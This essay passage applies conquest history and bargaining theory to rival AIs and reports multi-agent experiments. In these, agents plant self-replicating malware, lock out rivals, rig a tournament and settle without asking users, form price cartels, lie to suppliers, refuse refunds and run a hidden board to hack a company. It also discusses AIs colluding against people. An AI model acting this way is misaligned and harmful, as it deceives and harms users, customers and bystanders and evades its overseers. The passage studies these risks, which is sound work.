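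The timing of the Spaniards' feud matters for Kokotajlo's argument, because if they had fought one another only after crushing all resistance, the feud would be little evidence of whether infighting prevents conquest. Manco Inca, a puppet emperor who had turned against the Spaniards, besieged Cuzco in 1536, while their dispute over the city was still unresolved. The Spaniards held out with the help of Andean allies, whose numbers grew from under 1,000 to more than 4,000 during the siege. Two of Manco's brothers joined them.

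Manco withdrew to the mountains, where he and his successors kept an independent state until 1572. The Spanish civil wars probably helped it last that long, so the rivalry may have given some people decades of freedom. But Manco sheltered several of Almagro's defeated followers, and in the 1540s they stabbed him to death, apparently hoping the authorities would pardon them.

### Afonso and the missing failures

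Kokotajlo's remaining case is Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by capturing its main ports. He fought Portuguese defectors, took the port of Malacca against a rival's orders, and eventually lost his position through intrigue at home. He failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, so Kokotajlo is too generous in crediting him with completing his plan by that year.

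Albuquerque is still useful to the argument because some of his opponents had more cannon than he did, and he didn't have the help of an epidemic or a civil war. But he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he held ports from the sea without trying to conquer the empires behind them, which is a much smaller achievement than ruling Mexico.

Anyone who studies only successful conquerors will overestimate how often conquest succeeds. Kokotajlo replies that the three cases come from one small region and period, so luck is an unlikely explanation, and that he found Albuquerque while looking for a third example. In the talk, Kokotajlo guesses that between six and twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Narváez led one of them, taking 600 men to Florida in 1527, and Brokmann says four survived. Such failures show that conquest was risky,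 but few of them involved conquerors destroying each other, so they give little reason to hope that rivalry saves the people caught between rivals.

### Why the Mexica and Incas could not exploit the split

Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that the conquistadors could split the locals into factions while fighting among themselves, and asks why the locals did not split the conquistadors instead. The essay attributes this partly to the conquistadors' experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, whereas Atahualpa had never dealt with Europeans. The other reason is that the conquistadors were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating too, and so to be able to conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another.

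That phrase is too vague to explain much. If Cortés and Narváez had destroyed each other, one could just as easily say that they had been divided in the ways that mattered. A better explanation would be that the conquistadors shared a language, a religion and a king whose approval they all wanted. The king's authority also survived every Spanish civil war in Peru, so the territory stayed under Spanish government even when one conquistador defeated another. In 1546, rebels led by Pizarro's brother Gonzalo killed the viceroy, the king's highest official there, but two years later the king's side defeated the revolt and executed Gonzalo.

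The conquistadors shared a king, and their example shows only that people with a great deal in common can fight each other without giving up their conquests. A and B have no common ruler. They might cooperate for other reasons, but the case for that has to rest on facts about AIs.

### The role of disease

The most serious objection to Kokotajlo's explanation is that disease accounts for much of the Spanish conquest. McCaa reports that all historians agree that smallpox first reached central Mexico with Narváez's expedition. Velázquez had sent that fleet against another Spaniard, so a conflict among the Spaniards brought the Mexica a disease to which they had no immunity.

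Estimates of the epidemic's death toll vary widely. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts it at 5 to 8 million. The historian Francis Brooks has argued that the outbreak was mild, like those in Europe at the time. McCaa compared Spanish and native accounts and rejected that view, concluding that the epidemic killed less than half the population but far more than smallpox did in Spain. One reason for the higher toll was that adults and children fell ill together, which left nobody to bring them food and water.

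Readers including Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the essay on giving AIs freedom, stressed the role of disease. Kokotajlo then added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long history books.

The order of events supports part of that decision. Cortés had captured Moctezuma, allied with Tlaxcala and beaten Narváez before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in September or October 1520. Even if a third of the population died, the survivors outnumbered the Spaniards by thousands to one.

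However, Cortés had also lost Tenochtitlan by then, and he took it back only after the epidemic. Smallpox killed Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven him out, after a reign of only 80 days. A new Mexica ruler normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, and McCaa argues that Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do this before Cortés won the towns over one by one. Smallpox also killed some of Cortés's allies, including Maxixcatzin. But the Spaniards could replace a dead ally with a ruler of their choice, while the Mexica had lost the leader who held their alliances together.

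Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. Many historians think it killed the previous emperor and so set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. The caveat therefore seems right for both cases in which conquistadors overthrew an empire. Albuquerque succeeded without the help of an epidemic, but he did not overthrow an empire.

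This weakens Kokotajlo's claim that a small advantage in technology and cunning is enough. It does less to weaken the claim that people lose whichever contender wins, because the smallpox on Narváez's ships would have spread even if he had beaten Cortés.

### Conquerors who needed workers

The conquistadors also differed from A and B in wanting people's labour. McCaa quotes the licence for Cortés's expedition, under which Cortés was to survey the land and bring captives back to Cuba to look for gold. The Spaniards there were short of workers because violence and disease had nearly wiped out the native population of the Caribbean islands.

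That need gave the islanders very little protection, contrary to the principle at the start of this section, because the colonists could raid another island when their workers died. Being useful to a conqueror helps most when replacements are hard to find. Tlaxcala's army was hard to replace in 1520, which helps explain why its people got better terms than the islanders, though they too suffered a catastrophic fall in population.

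If AIs had robots that could do all the work, people would lose even the weak protection of being useful as labourers. But those AIs would also have no reason to enslave anyone, and might ignore people who lived on land they did not want. The Spanish conquests don't show which of these effects would matter more, because the conquistadors depended on native soldiers, porters and miners throughout. Tasmania, which Assadi treats as the clearest case of total dispossession, is a closer comparison, because the settlers wanted land for sheep and had little use for the inhabitants' labour. The settlers all answered to the British government, though, so Tasmania cannot show whether a rival power would have made any difference.

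## Whether rival AIs would fight or make a deal

Unlike the conquistadors, whose king could end their quarrels, A and B have nobody above them. They might still keep the peace, because fighting destroys what both of them want. If B bombs a power station and then captures it, B gets only the wreckage. Some people therefore expect a settlement rather than a protective rivalry or a long war, because they think capable AIs would foresee the waste.

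States face the same choice between fighting and making a deal, and they often fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what prevents them from finding a deal that both sides would prefer to war. The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose to when fighting is expensive.

### The bargaining range

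Suppose A and B dispute a region worth 100 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole region, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. B does better than that whenever A gets less than 75, so both sides would prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 75 to a war.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 30, so some deal exists whenever fighting causes any loss. If A were stronger, it would get a better deal, but a deal would still exist.

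The result assumes that the rivals can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon considers both assumptions mild for states, which can pay each other or link one dispute to another. Even Mafia families have used lotteries to divide construction contracts. A and B could easily divide land, electricity and chips. Their attitude to risk is harder to predict. Training might produce an AI that cares only about complete control, and such an AI would prefer a 60 percent chance of the whole region to a guaranteed 60 percent of it.

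The model also includes only the losses that the two sides suffer themselves. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks such wars are common. A and B resemble those leaders, because they would count a wrecked chip factory as a loss, but not a wrecked city that neither of them used. If each expected to lose only 2 from the fighting itself, the range of deals that both would prefer to war would run only from 58 to 62, and a small misjudgement could make them miss it.

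### Hidden strength

Rivals can have no deal that both would accept if they disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.8. A wants at least 60 − 15 = 45 and B wants at least 80 − 15 = 65. Together they want at least 110, so no split of 100 can satisfy both.

Fearon argues that two fully rational rivals with the same information would reach the same estimate of who would win, so if their estimates differ, one must know something the other does not. For example, one AI, B, might have a weapon that its rival, A, does not know about. If B told A about the weapon, A would have little reason to believe it, since B would gain by making the claim even if it were false. Proving the claim could also make the weapon useless. If the weapon is a flaw that B has found in A's software, B can prove that the flaw exists only by showing A what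 to repair.

War can also break out when both sides know the odds of winning. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would do 5 or 35 units of damage to B, and considers the two equally likely. If the damage is 5, B will accept any share of at least 35. If it is 35, B will accept as little as 5. A can demand 65 and be sure of getting it, or demand 95 and risk a war worth 45 to A. The larger demand is worth 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 45 = 70 on average, so A makes it and accepts a 50 percent risk of war. Fearon shows that talking beforehand doesn't reduce the risk in a game like this, because B would claim that the damage would be small whether or not that was true.

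In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's account to a war between AIs and people, and expects such errors to be unusually likely. Scores on AI tests don't show how likely an AI is to win a war. Nobody can easily read an AI's plans from its internal workings, AIs can behave unpredictably in new situations, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from.

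All of this would also make it hard for B to judge A. But some of Goldstein's other reasons apply only when people are on one side, such as the assumption that AIs will always obey, or the difficulty of comparing human bodies with computers. Two AIs built on similar hardware and trained on similar data would probably understand each other better than either understood a human general, though they could still hide things from each other.

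### A deal that will not last

Now suppose that A and B agree about the odds, but A is about to finish a chip plant that will raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.95. After that, a war would be worth 95 − 15 = 80 to A, so B could expect at most 20 from any deal. Fighting now would be worth 40 − 15 = 25 to B. B therefore attacks, although both would do better under a permanent 60–40 split.

This is a commitment problem: a deal that would suit both sides fails because B cannot trust A to keep it. A can promise to stick to 60–40, but nothing will hold it to that promise once the plant is running. Fearon points out that B fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it does not fear a future attack.

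A might try to buy B off in advance. Fearon's fuller model allows this by treating the prize as an income, here 100 per period forever. If B's discount factor is 0.9, fighting now is worth 40 / (1 − 0.9) − 15 = 385 to B. The most A can offer before the plant opens is the whole 100 for one period. After that, A would leave B only 3.5 per period, just enough to deter a later war. B attacks because the whole offer is worth only 131.5 to it, less than the 385 from fighting now.

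With a discount factor of 0.5, the war would be worth only 65, so B would take the payment. With these numbers, B would fight only if the discount factor were above about 0.65. In Thompson's model of the zinc miners, patience led an AI to spare the people it lived off, but here patience leads an AI to attack a rival that is growing stronger. Patient AIs might therefore steal less from people but fight one another more readily.

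An advantage from striking first can prevent a deal in a similar way. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first, but only 0.4 if B did. A then needs at least 80 − 15 = 65 to hold back, and B needs 60 − 15 = 45. These again add up to more than 100, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until that summer. A cyberattack that disabled a rival in seconds might give a larger advantage than any army had in 1914, though backups in many places would reduce that advantage.

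### How quickly power could shift

The political scientist Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts with AI: systems improve as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they can help design better systems. In Goldstein's case, the AIs grow more powerful while people do not. But A and B could grow together without upsetting the balance between them, so the danger would come from one jumping ahead. A gradual lead is less dangerous than a jump because the rivals can keep adjusting their deal as the lead grows.

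Judging from history, a coming shift in power makes war more likely but not certain. German leaders accepted the risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army, but Fearon thinks this fear mattered only in combination with other causes. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not try to preserve that monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union. American voters and allies might not have tolerated such an attack, whereas A and B would have no voters to restrain them.

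The rising side can sometimes keep the peace by sharing its gains. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, a state that won territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, a practice known as compensation. A could give B some of its new chips or the design of its plant. But these would also help B in a fight, so B could use them to demand more. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it thought he would do this, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning. That is more likely with a single decisive algorithm, which can't be handed over in parts, than with chips, which can be transferred a few at a time.

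### What else could lead AIs to fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* describes two ways a war between AIs that destroyed what people value could come about. The AIs might not regard the war as costly, or they might become able to start it before they were able to avoid it. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni in the same series, lists the conditions in more detail. The list is meant to cover every case, apart from a few implausible ones, in which AIs that rationally pursue their goals could end up in a war that all of them would have preferred to avoid.

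Rival AIs could fight for the reasons Fearon identified: hidden information, the inability to make binding promises, and a prize that they can neither divide nor assign by lottery. They could also fight because of miscoordination, in which a peaceful outcome is available but they fail to reach it together. Suppose A irreversibly programs its weapons to fire unless it gets 70, hoping that B will give way. B has the same idea and programs its own to fire unless it gets 50. Each would have accepted the other's demand, but the two demands add up to 120, which is more than there is to divide. Here the ability to make binding commitments causes the war. Clifton suggests adding a fallback, such as a promise to start a second round of bargaining if the first demands clash, but this fails if the fallbacks clash too.

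AIs might also have goals, such as spite, that make them more willing to fight. If developers repeatedly keep whichever of two AIs scores higher, an AI can survive by lowering its rival's score, and it may come to value the rival's losses for their own sake. Suppose A and B each count every unit the other loses as half a unit gained. In the original example, A would then refuse anything below 55 and B anything below 35, so the bargaining range would shrink from 45–75 to 55–65. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be so spiteful that no deal could satisfy it, but milder spite would still make the other causes of war more dangerous.

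None of these conditions requires the AIs to be misaligned. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls an AI intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. Suppose A and B faithfully served different governments that both claimed the region. Each AI could still hide weapons, and B would still have a reason to attack before A's plant opened.

An intent-aligned AI could ask its overseers before starting a war, which is a safeguard. But an early design choice might leave it unable to make binding promises or reveal what it knows. It might unintentionally distort its overseers' preferences while advising them. Or a disaster might prevent the overseers from stopping an AI that had misunderstood their wishes. Alignment would also help because an AI that cared about its side's citizens would want to avoid their deaths, so it would accept a wider range of deals instead of fighting.

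### Reading each other's code

AIs may have ways of making peace that states lack. A government cannot show a rival exactly how it will decide next year, but an AI might let its rival read the program that will make the decision. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how this could bring peace even in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking would otherwise be each side's best choice. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then attack. However, CliqueBot would not bring peace between A and B if their programs included their goals, because their goals differ and so their code would too.

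*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and attacks otherwise. Other programs can't exploit it, because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate in return.

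Andrew Critch and colleagues had already shown that two DupocBots cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of S exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this "if" statement can also prove S itself. The proof therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

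Real AIs would be much harder to read, because modern systems consist largely of billions of learned numbers, with no short list of rules to reason about. Even short programs have been hard to analyse. In a 2013 tournament whose entrants could read each other's code, analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). AIs have since improved, and the best language models scored above 85 percent on a test of reasoning about such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). But that accuracy would not guarantee that an AI had read its rival correctly, and a mistake about the rival's weapons could be fatal.

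Even partial knowledge of each other may help rival AIs cooperate. An AI might be able to question its rival without inspecting its inner workings, or might know only which company built it. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that the more the programs could learn about each other, the more they cooperated. But each program made only a single choice between two actions, which is far simpler than negotiating how to divide a planet.

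B would also have to know that A was running the code it had shown B, and that A had no second army of machines elsewhere. Methods for checking this might also help people, because a tool that exposed A's plans to B could expose them to a human inspector. People would need to have the tool and be able to act on what it revealed before A became too strong to stop.

Inspection might also solve the problem of the secret weapon. Clifton describes a scheme in which each AI makes a copy of itself, and the copies examine each other and report only what the AIs need to make a deal. For example, the copies might report that A would win with probability 0.6, without revealing the flaw B had found in A's software. A and B could then split the region 60–40. The scheme requires a computer that neither AI can spy on, and a promise from both AIs not to misuse any information that leaks.

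### A successor with merged goals

A and B could go further and build a new AI to rule for both. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a scenario in which AIs work out precise descriptions of their own goals, design a successor that pursues a weighted sum of those goals, and hand over all their resources to it. This would deal with the commitment problem, because A would no longer be a separate power that could grow stronger and demand new terms.

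However, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of the two AIs' goals can end up giving all the land to one of them. Suppose each unit of land is worth one point to whichever AI's goal it serves, and the successor gives A's points a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. The successor gets the highest total by devoting all 100 units to A's records, since every unit used for B's factories scores less. B would never agree to that, so the AIs would need fixed shares, or goals for which each additional unit of land was worth less than the last. Clifton describes a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty, which avoids the problem if the treaty specifies the shares.

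While the successor was being built, each AI could try to sabotage the design in its own favour, and whichever handed over its weapons first would be defenceless against the other. The post on mutually misaligned AGIs acknowledges the risk of sabotage but notes that people manage to agree on treaties, and suggests that cryptography might let the AIs approve the successor only if it had the promised goals. The AIs would also have to know how to give an AI a chosen goal. A and B exist because their makers couldn't do this, and A might not be able to either until it was considerably more capable than people.

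*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that AIs might instead change their own goals to get better at cooperating, bargaining and making promises. If A came to value keeping promises for their own sake, and B could see this, B would have less reason to attack before A's plant opened. The same technique would also make A's threats more believable, and Clifton warns that being better able to commit could lead AIs to make more threats.

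These methods may also come too late, because AIs may be able to start a devastating war years before they can inspect each other or build a successor. The simulated conflicts in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) are not reassuring, since most wars between today's language models began almost immediately. Even an AI that knew how to make itself transparent might delay doing so if the work would let a rival get ahead. Clifton adds that some very complex AIs might never be able to verify each other easily, because the only way to learn how one would act might be to run an enormous simulation of it. The case for a settlement is therefore stronger for mature superintelligences than for the AIs that come before them.

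### Why a settlement might leave people out

A settlement would spare people a war between A and B, but it might not give them anything else. The post on mutually misaligned AGIs illustrates how people could be excluded with its story of the tribe between two industrial nations. Both nations want the tribe's land but hate each other, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection.

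The tribe's offer is good, and the nation considers it. But its diplomats meet the other nation's diplomats far more often than they meet the tribe, and they share a history that the tribe doesn't know. The nation's diplomats hint at the tribe's offer to win small concessions. The other nation guesses what is happening and makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations agree to exploit the tribe together. They can do this because they negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than with anyone else, not because they have become friends.

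In Fearon's model of bargaining, an AI could benefit from people's offer of help without giving them anything in return. Suppose people offer to help A against its rival B, and their help would raise A's chance of winning a fight from 0.6 to 0.7. If both sides would previously have preferred a deal giving A 45–75% of the disputed resources to fighting, that range moves to 55–85%. A can use the offer to demand about 10 percentage points more from B, then settle without calling on people. People might do better by insisting that A give them something first, but A could refuse if B was likely to settle anyway.

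In the post's scenario, people cannot join the AIs' treaty because they don't know how to describe their own values precisely or check that a successor shares them. One of the AIs could teach them, but it would gain little by doing so, since adding another party to the treaty would shrink the other parties' shares.

Rival colonial powers sometimes made such deals, though they fought more often. In 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands along a line in the Atlantic, without consulting anyone who lived there. Great powers have also made deals that protected a weaker country. In 1839 they guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because none wanted another to control it, and the guarantee held until Germany invaded in 1914. A and B might likewise agree to leave a populated region alone if each feared what the other would do with it. If they merged into one successor, that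 fear would disappear, and the region would lose its protection.

People might still bargain with AIs that have settled with each other, but a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off than before. Suppose they have land worth 40 to them and would be left with 10 if they refused a deal. They would accept an offer of 15, though this is less than the 40 they started with. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if it failed, which may be less than they had before AI existed.

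Mohseni's model treats the AIs as a single party, which fits A and B once they have settled. Suppose AI has made every resource four times as productive for people, so they need only a quarter of the world's resources to live as well as before. An AI that didn't care about them would agree to give them that quarter only if losing their work, together with any damage they could do, would reduce its potential output by more than a quarter. As the AI became more capable, it would probably need their work less, and the same damage would matter less to it. A power cut that reduced its output by 30 units would be a serious threat when it could produce 100, but a minor one when it could produce 1,000.

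## What AI agents have done when their goals clashed

Researchers can partly test whether rival AIs would fight or make a deal, because AI agents already compete on a small scale. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a long task by itself, such as writing software or running a shop. No current agent is a superintelligence, and people chose nearly all the goals in these experiments. But the agents themselves chose whether to attack, bargain or give way, and some of their choices would have hurt people who weren't involved.

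### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment closest to A and B. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started three copies of one model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language (Rust, Go and TypeScript, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*). At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model. They got the idea from something Claude agents had done in real use.

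Every model soon treated the other agents as deliberately obstructing it, though each was only following its instructions. The agents locked one another out of accounts and repeatedly shut down one another's programs. They also planted harmful code, some of it able to copy itself, and disguised it as another agent's work.

The researchers classed a run as ending by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the newer and more capable Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents realised their instructions conflicted, removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked a human to step in.

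This supports the view that capable AIs would settle. However, in some runs, one copy of Mythos 5 won by locking out the others, and only then restored their access and negotiated a truce. Anthropic found that more capable models were not necessarily better at cooperating, and that they could use force more quickly. Such a truce depends on the winner choosing to undo its victory. If A had disabled B's weapons, it would have little reason to give them back.

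In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents invented a tournament to settle their conflict over the program, which they could not divide. They agreed to measure how well it performed in each language and to let the winner keep it. But in one run, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral while probably favouring Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program and dropped their users' instructions. The agents agreed to this settlement without asking any of the users.

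The program had no real users, so the fighting harmed nobody outside the experiment. On a working service, customers would have faced repeated failures as the agents undid one another's work. One agent, running on a model called Mythos Preview, argued for locking out its rivals. It acknowledged that this would be very aggressive, but reasoned that an endless fight would leave the service unusable. An AI could justify seizing control of a city's electricity supply in the same way.

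The truces may also have been unusually easy to reach. The agents were copies of one model, so each could guess how the others would reason. People had set their goals and could change them, so an agent could hand the dispute to a human without abandoning its purpose, whereas A and B have nobody to ask. But the copies still sabotaged one another despite having the same training, which counts against the idea that AIs with a common origin would be loyal to each other from the start.

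### Crowding a shared system

Agents can also get in each other's way without attacking. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent had a reason to ask more often if the others did, but together they jammed the system they all needed. No one else in the experiment depended on the queue. If a hospital had shared it, the hospital's jobs would have been stuck too, even though no agent was hostile to the hospital.

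Anthropic attributes such failures partly to how similarly the agents behave. In another test, 18 of 30 agents gave their part of a project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. Human users would probably vary more, and some would wait. Agents from different companies might also vary more, so a test with copies of one model probably exaggerates the danger. A shared forum where agents can agree on rules might help, but only if they are willing to use it.

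Agents can avoid clashes by working in separate files. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, agents running on older models proposed hundreds of changes that often conflicted, and then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by each staying in their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, even when the agents avoided conflicts.

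### Cartels

Competition between sellers usually helps customers by lowering prices, an everyday example of how rivalry might protect people. Anthropic tested this with a standard economic game in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

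Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for an item, and customers want 90 items in total. If a price war pushes the price down to 10, the sellers earn nothing. If they instead settle on a price of 14 and share the sales equally, each earns 30 × 4 = 120, and customers together pay 360 more than they would have during the price war.

*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports a similar result from simulated auctions of eight rounds each, in which every model tested used a messaging channel to negotiate and enforce price floors, although no prompt had suggested this. The agents in both studies found it easy to cooperate because they all wanted money and could all get more of it at once. A and B want different things from the same land, so they would find it harder to reach a deal, but they would have the same reason as those agents to make other people bear the losses.

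### The vending machine tests

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer contest called Vending-Bench Arena. Agents built on different models run vending machines at one location and compete to finish a simulated year with the most money. They can email suppliers and each other. In an early 2026 game, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude also steered competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

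Customers also lost money on faulty items. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for such items and paid none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid every refund and still earned more than Opus 4.7 in the arena, so an agent did not have to cheat its customers to win.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 traces part of this misconduct to training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this unintentionally made the model more dishonest. The company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found none of the earlier deception in the new model, but it was much worse at business. In the solo version of the test, which starts each model with $500, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 at its better setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

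Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. The missing training may not explain the whole decline, because at its highest setting Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long that it kept running out of working memory, and it did better when it reasoned less.

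Dropping the training did not end the misconduct. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Anderson's Cooperative AI Foundation article, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, incorrectly says that the bad behaviour disappeared in this model. In one case, it agreed to collude and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price. These threats kept the price high, although customers would have gained from an actual price war.

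Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, it usually seemed worried about the consequences rather than the ethics. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given moral reasons more often. Fear of the consequences would not restrain an AI too strong for people to punish.

The next models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena games in which Claude Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations and GPT-5.5 always refused. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could control the competitor's prices. Despite these tactics, Fable 5 finished last in the arena.

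Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models released later. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, but its successor Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In one run, however, Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 elsewhere for a soda when it was actually paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

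| Model | Price-fixing | Treatment of suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less than earlier Claude models | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games | Lied to a supplier about a competing offer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
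| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |

Rivalry between AIs cannot explain all of this, because several of the lies to suppliers came from runs with no competing AI. In those runs, the instruction to make money was enough. The models also often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers weren't real, although earlier in one run it had called price-fixing wrong even in a simulation. Such a model might treat real customers better, or it might find another reason to withhold their refunds.

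### Competing for an audience

Competition can also harm the people that AIs are competing to win over. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to succeed in simulated markets, elections and social media. The models got better at winning, and they also became more deceptive:

| Contest | Gain from training | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 percent more sales | 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing |
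| Elections | 4.9 percent more of the vote | 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5 percent more engagement | 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Deception increased even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so they don't show how common the deception was. A rise of 188.6 percent could mean going from 1 false post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 in 100 to about 58. The audiences were simulated, and real voters might be harder or easier to fool.

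Even so, the result shows a weakness in the idea that people can protect themselves by choosing between AIs. Thompson's miners, for example, have to know which AI would take less from them. If both AIs learn what persuades miners to come, and false promises persuade better than true ones, the miners could move to the AI that will rob them. Being able to leave would then help them much less.

### Simulated nuclear crises

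Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested a more violent kind of rivalry in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. In almost all the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing, though some reduced the level of violence.

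The bystanders in this contest were the two countries' imaginary populations, and a real war of this kind would have killed many of them. But the models were role-playing a nuclear crisis and might act differently with real weapons. They were also older than the models that reached truces in Anthropic's experiment, and they had no human to hand the dispute to. These differences make the two studies hard to compare, but together the studies suggest that whether today's models fight depends a great deal on the situation. A high rate of truces in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another.

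Earlier war games had similar results. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models that are now far out of date ran imaginary countries. All five showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

### Agents that coordinated without permission

In 2026, AI agents also worked together without authorisation, and this time they affected people outside the experiments. In August, OpenAI researchers described how a group of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking. Anderson recounts that the agents set up a hidden message board, shared methods of attack and began calling themselves a "swarm". Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI at one point erased the board without noticing what it was, and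 the agents later rebuilt it.

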